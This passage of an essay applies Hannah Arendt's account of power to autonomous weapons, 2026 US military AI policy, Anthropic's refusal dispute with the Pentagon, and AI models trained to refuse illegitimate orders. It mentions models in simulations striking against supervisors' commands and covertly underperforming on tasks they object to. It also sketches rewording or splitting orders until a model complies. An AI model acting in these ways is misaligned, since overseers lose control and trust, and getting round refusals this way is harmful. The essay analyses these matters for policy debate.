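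Even a binding agreement might not restrain the ruler Arendt imagined. The convention applies to armed conflict, and a 2001 amendment expressly excludes riots and similar disturbances, so it would usually not cover a government that fired on a crowd in its own capital. A proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) comes closer to addressing the problem, because it would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, the kind a push-button ruler needs. But that ban too would apply only in war, unless countries also wrote it into their laws on policing.

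American policy on autonomous weapons rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to the department's DoD ManTech website, the directive aims to leave commanders and operators with "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must give some weapons an additional review before development and again before use. The directive does not require a person to approve each target.

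On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive. The purpose, according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports Gallego's fears that hasty changes would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that enemies might manipulate the weapons to cause such accidents.

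*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's defence bill stresses human judgment and responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill does not explain what that judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the bill's provisions, said that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Meanwhile, the Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials now have deadlines to meet.

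### Whether one approving officer is enough

None of these rules specifies how many people must agree to an attack, although Arendt's argument depends on numbers. A requirement for human control would not exclude even her exception, the man with the push button, because he is a human being in full control.

A rule could require someone other than the ruler to approve an attack on protesters. If one officer in ten would refuse, the ruler would have a 90 per cent chance of getting approval from the first officer he asked. He could dismiss anyone who refused and ask the next. He could also choose a reliable man in advance, which the Hungarian government could not do in October 1956 because it needed thousands of men at once.

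One person can still make a great difference. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. But Petrov was doubting a computer, not defying an order to kill. Human approval is best at catching such errors, and much of the case for it is about errors. In KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, for example, the Red Cross contrasts autonomous weapons, which can be unpredictable, with a bullet, whose path is predictable. But the ruler Arendt describes is dangerous even if his machines never make a mistake.

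A rule could restore the dependence Arendt described only if it required approval from many people whom the ruler could not choose. If twelve people all had to agree, and each independently had a one in ten chance of refusing, there would be a 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent, chance that at least one would refuse. No army would accept this in battle, where a delay of minutes can be fatal. The rule makes more sense for armed machines used at home, since a government facing unarmed protesters can nearly always wait an hour.

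Such a rule would also need someone who could make the ruler follow it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy prevent them from doing so. A government could therefore remove the approving officer from such a weapon by changing the policy, without any new technology, and the officers whose approval it no longer needed would have no way to stop it. A law that only the legislature could change would be harder to get round, as long as the legislature and the courts were still working.

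### A supplier that refuses

In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By early 2026 it wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic accepted most military work but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that it had no plans to use AI for either purpose, but that a private company should not decide what the military could lawfully do.

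Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He thought mass surveillance at home was incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that current models were not reliable enough to power the weapons and could not be trusted to show the judgment of professional troops. He allowed that such weapons might one day prove necessary and offered to help with research on making them more reliable.

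The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label governments normally use against firms with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night and said it included similar limits. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the department had made under a second law.

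The June memorandum went further than punishing one company. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), departments must ensure that no outside entity can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" AI on which American forces depend. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* links this clause to the Anthropic dispute and explains that a company could not withdraw a model from military use even if it had safety concerns. *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Any exemption is limited to a year, according to Small Wars Journal.

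A company whose staff refuse together has power in Arendt's sense. The government evidently thought that a supplier's withdrawal could hurt it, since it would otherwise have had little reason to forbid withdrawal. But if any one of four suppliers could do the work, all four would have to refuse to stop it. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, so the refusal did begin to spread between companies, somewhat as it had between soldiers in Budapest, but not far enough to leave the department without a supplier.

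The memorandum also makes a supplier's refusal less like a soldier's. A soldier who has obeyed many orders can still refuse the next one when he sees what it involves. Under the new rule, a company has to decide whether to refuse before the military depends on its model, when it can only guess what the orders will be. The rule forbids things like the remote switch that Kingston imagined, with which a manufacturer might disable weapons after selling them.

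Amodei's reason for refusing the weapons, that they are unreliable, would not help much against a push-button ruler either. It would no longer apply once engineers made the weapons reliable, and such a ruler needs reliable weapons. His objection to mass surveillance would still apply as the technology improved, because better surveillance would make the problem worse.

The department's complaint about a private veto also deserves an answer. American voters did not choose Amodei, and a company that can withhold its models from a tyrant can also withhold them from a democracy that is defending itself. Arendt's account of power does not help Anthropic here, because its employees' ability to act in concert does not give them authority over the public's army. The best defence of the refusal is that Anthropic only declined to sell a service for two purposes and left the government free to buy from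 someone else, roughly as a citizen does by refusing to enlist.

### Machines trained to refuse

Anthropic also wants its models to be able to refuse. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it tries to train into its models. One passage repeats much of Arendt's argument about helpers. People who seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to cooperate, and AI could remove this check by doing the helpers' work. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such people need, and to refuse to help them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It wants Claude to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

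The constitution gives Claude several questions for judging whether someone's pursuit of power is legitimate. Is the person using methods widely accepted as fair, such as winning an election, or fraud and coercion? Can courts, a free press or other institutions still hold them to account? Do they act openly, or does the plan depend on secrecy?

Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues propose a different standard in *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article in the Fordham Law Review about AI agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. They call an agent that would break the law for its owner an "AI henchman". They want developers to build agents that serve their owners loyally but refuse illegal actions, and they think this matters most in government. Because software can't be imprisoned, the usual legal threats work badly on it, so they want designers to build in respect for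 the law beforehand. Current models can read ordinary legal language, so programmers don't have to attempt the impractical task of translating every statute into code.

A legal standard has an important advantage over a company's constitution, because legislatures and courts made the law, while Anthropic wrote its constitution itself. But a ruler can also use the law as a tool. Arendt discussed this problem in *Eichmann in Jerusalem*. Eichmann maintained that he had obeyed the law as well as his orders, and in Nazi Germany Hitler's word had the force of law. The judges thought a soldier should recognise a manifestly unlawful order. Arendt replied that this test assumes a country whose laws are normally decent. By the standards of the Third Reich, the irregular order was Himmler's instruction in 1944 to stop the killing.

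A law-following machine would therefore be most useful in the early stages of a dictatorship, when a president would still have to break the law to cancel an election. Once he controls the legislature and the courts, he can make his orders legal. O'Keefe and his colleagues can limit the damage by tying the machines to constitutional rights as well as statutes, but someone would still have to interpret those rights, and a ruler would want to appoint that person. Claude's questions about fairness and accountability do not depend on what the ruler has made legal, but they leave more to the model's judgment.

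### Whoever trains the machine

The most obvious objection is that the people who train a machine decide what it refuses. Chamayou raised this against Arkin's lawful robots, and it also applies to Claude. Anthropic can tell Claude to refuse Anthropic's own illegitimate requests, but it can also write a new constitution and train the next model on that. The current constitution covers the company's general-purpose models, not every specialised model it makes. A government could train its own model, or download one and retrain it until it stopped refusing.

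Many weapons would not need a model that understands orders. The software that guides a drone to a vehicle cannot recognise a massacre, so it could not refuse to take part in one. A model's refusal would hinder a ruler mainly in tasks that require judgment, such as deciding which of a million messages show that someone is organising a strike.

Outsiders would also find it hard to know which kind of machine a government had. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare the problem with nuclear inspections. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked identical from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Researchers have no comparable measurement for AI that all experts would accept. A parliament could pass a law requiring robots to refuse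 to fire on protesters, but nobody could confirm by inspecting a robot that it would refuse.

The opposite objection is that a machine that can disobey a tyrant can also disobey anyone else. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which models carried out nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, whereas a soldier's conscience is supposed to prevent such violence. A model might also disobey covertly by doing worse work on tasks it objected to, and its owners might not notice.

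Anthropic limits how Claude may refuse. Claude can decline a task as a conscientious objector, but it should not lie about what it is doing, sabotage the work or resist when the people responsible for it want to correct it or shut it down. Even if someone steals the model, it should only stop helping and become passive.

This makes a dangerous kind of disobedience less likely, but it also weakens the refusal. Claude may refuse to take part, as General Xu did when he declined to lead his men into Beijing, but it may not join the other side, as Colonel Maléter did with his tanks in Budapest. A model that refuses deprives the ruler of one helper without helping his opponents, and he can replace it as Deng replaced Xu. The tradeoff seems justified at present. If nobody can yet verify what a model will do, a model prepared to take up arms against governments it judged illegitimate would be a worse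 risk than one that only steps aside.

### One disposition in many copies

A model's refusal differs from a soldier's in another way that matters more for Arendt's argument. She held that obedience depends on opinion and on how many people share it. Four hundred riflemen each have their own opinion, though they may influence one another, while four hundred copies of a model all run on the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anthropic's constitution lists this among the differences between Claude and a human professional, and says that the copies' choices are highly correlated and their mistakes can compound.

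If a battalion needs 200 of its 400 conscripts for an attack, and each man independently has a 60 per cent chance of refusing, it will almost certainly not get enough men. If 400 robots instead run on one model with a 60 per cent chance of refusing such orders, either all of them refuse or none does, and the attack goes ahead 40 per cent of the time. The robots then provide no more protection than requiring the approval of one officer who is equally likely to refuse.

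Shared weights can also work against the ruler. A soldier who objects may keep quiet because he expects the others to shoot and fears being punished alone. With copies of a model, if one is disposed to refuse, they all are. The ruler also can't search among them for the loyal one in a hundred, as Iran's government could among its citizens. If a model reliably refuses to help with a massacre, he has to find or train a different one.

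The ruler may not need to if he can word the order so that the robots obey it. He could describe the protesters as armed terrorists, or divide the operation into small tasks that look harmless separately. If each new wording had only a 5 per cent chance of working, and the attempts were independent, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 92 per cent of the time. Any wording that worked on one copy would probably work on the rest. The ruler can also start again after each refusal with a fresh copy that has no memory of it, whereas a battalion that has refused one order becomes suspicious of the next.

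Some of this would change if a government had to use several models from different makers. The requirement would help only if each model had a necessary part in the operation, so that any of them could stop it by refusing. If the ruler could choose among the models, variety would help him, because he would need only one that obeyed.

It is harder to say whether a model can have an opinion at all. Arendt thought people form opinions by hearing how things look to others, and copies of one model differ too little to offer one another many other views. In *The Human Condition* she also held that nobody can store power for an emergency. Training a model to refuse is an attempt to store something like power, by fixing now what machines will do when a ruler gives the order years later. One advantage is that the ruler cannot frighten the model or threaten its family. But the people whose views shaped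 the refusal may have died or changed their minds, and the refusal does not require them to act together when the order comes. In Arendt's terms, the machine is still an implement, with a restriction that its makers chose.

In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a lecture from 1964, Arendt also considered why some people refuse when most do not. She observed that respectable Germans who held firmly to moral rules had often exchanged them for Hitler's almost overnight, because they were used to having rules and did not much mind which. Those who would not take part had asked themselves whether they could live with themselves after committing murder. A model that refuses because of its training resembles the rule-followers in one respect, because whoever controls the training can change its rules. But Anthropic says it hopes Claude will understand the reasons for its values and hold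 them as its own. Even if it succeeds, a copy of Claude that keeps no memory of its actions would not have to live with having done them.
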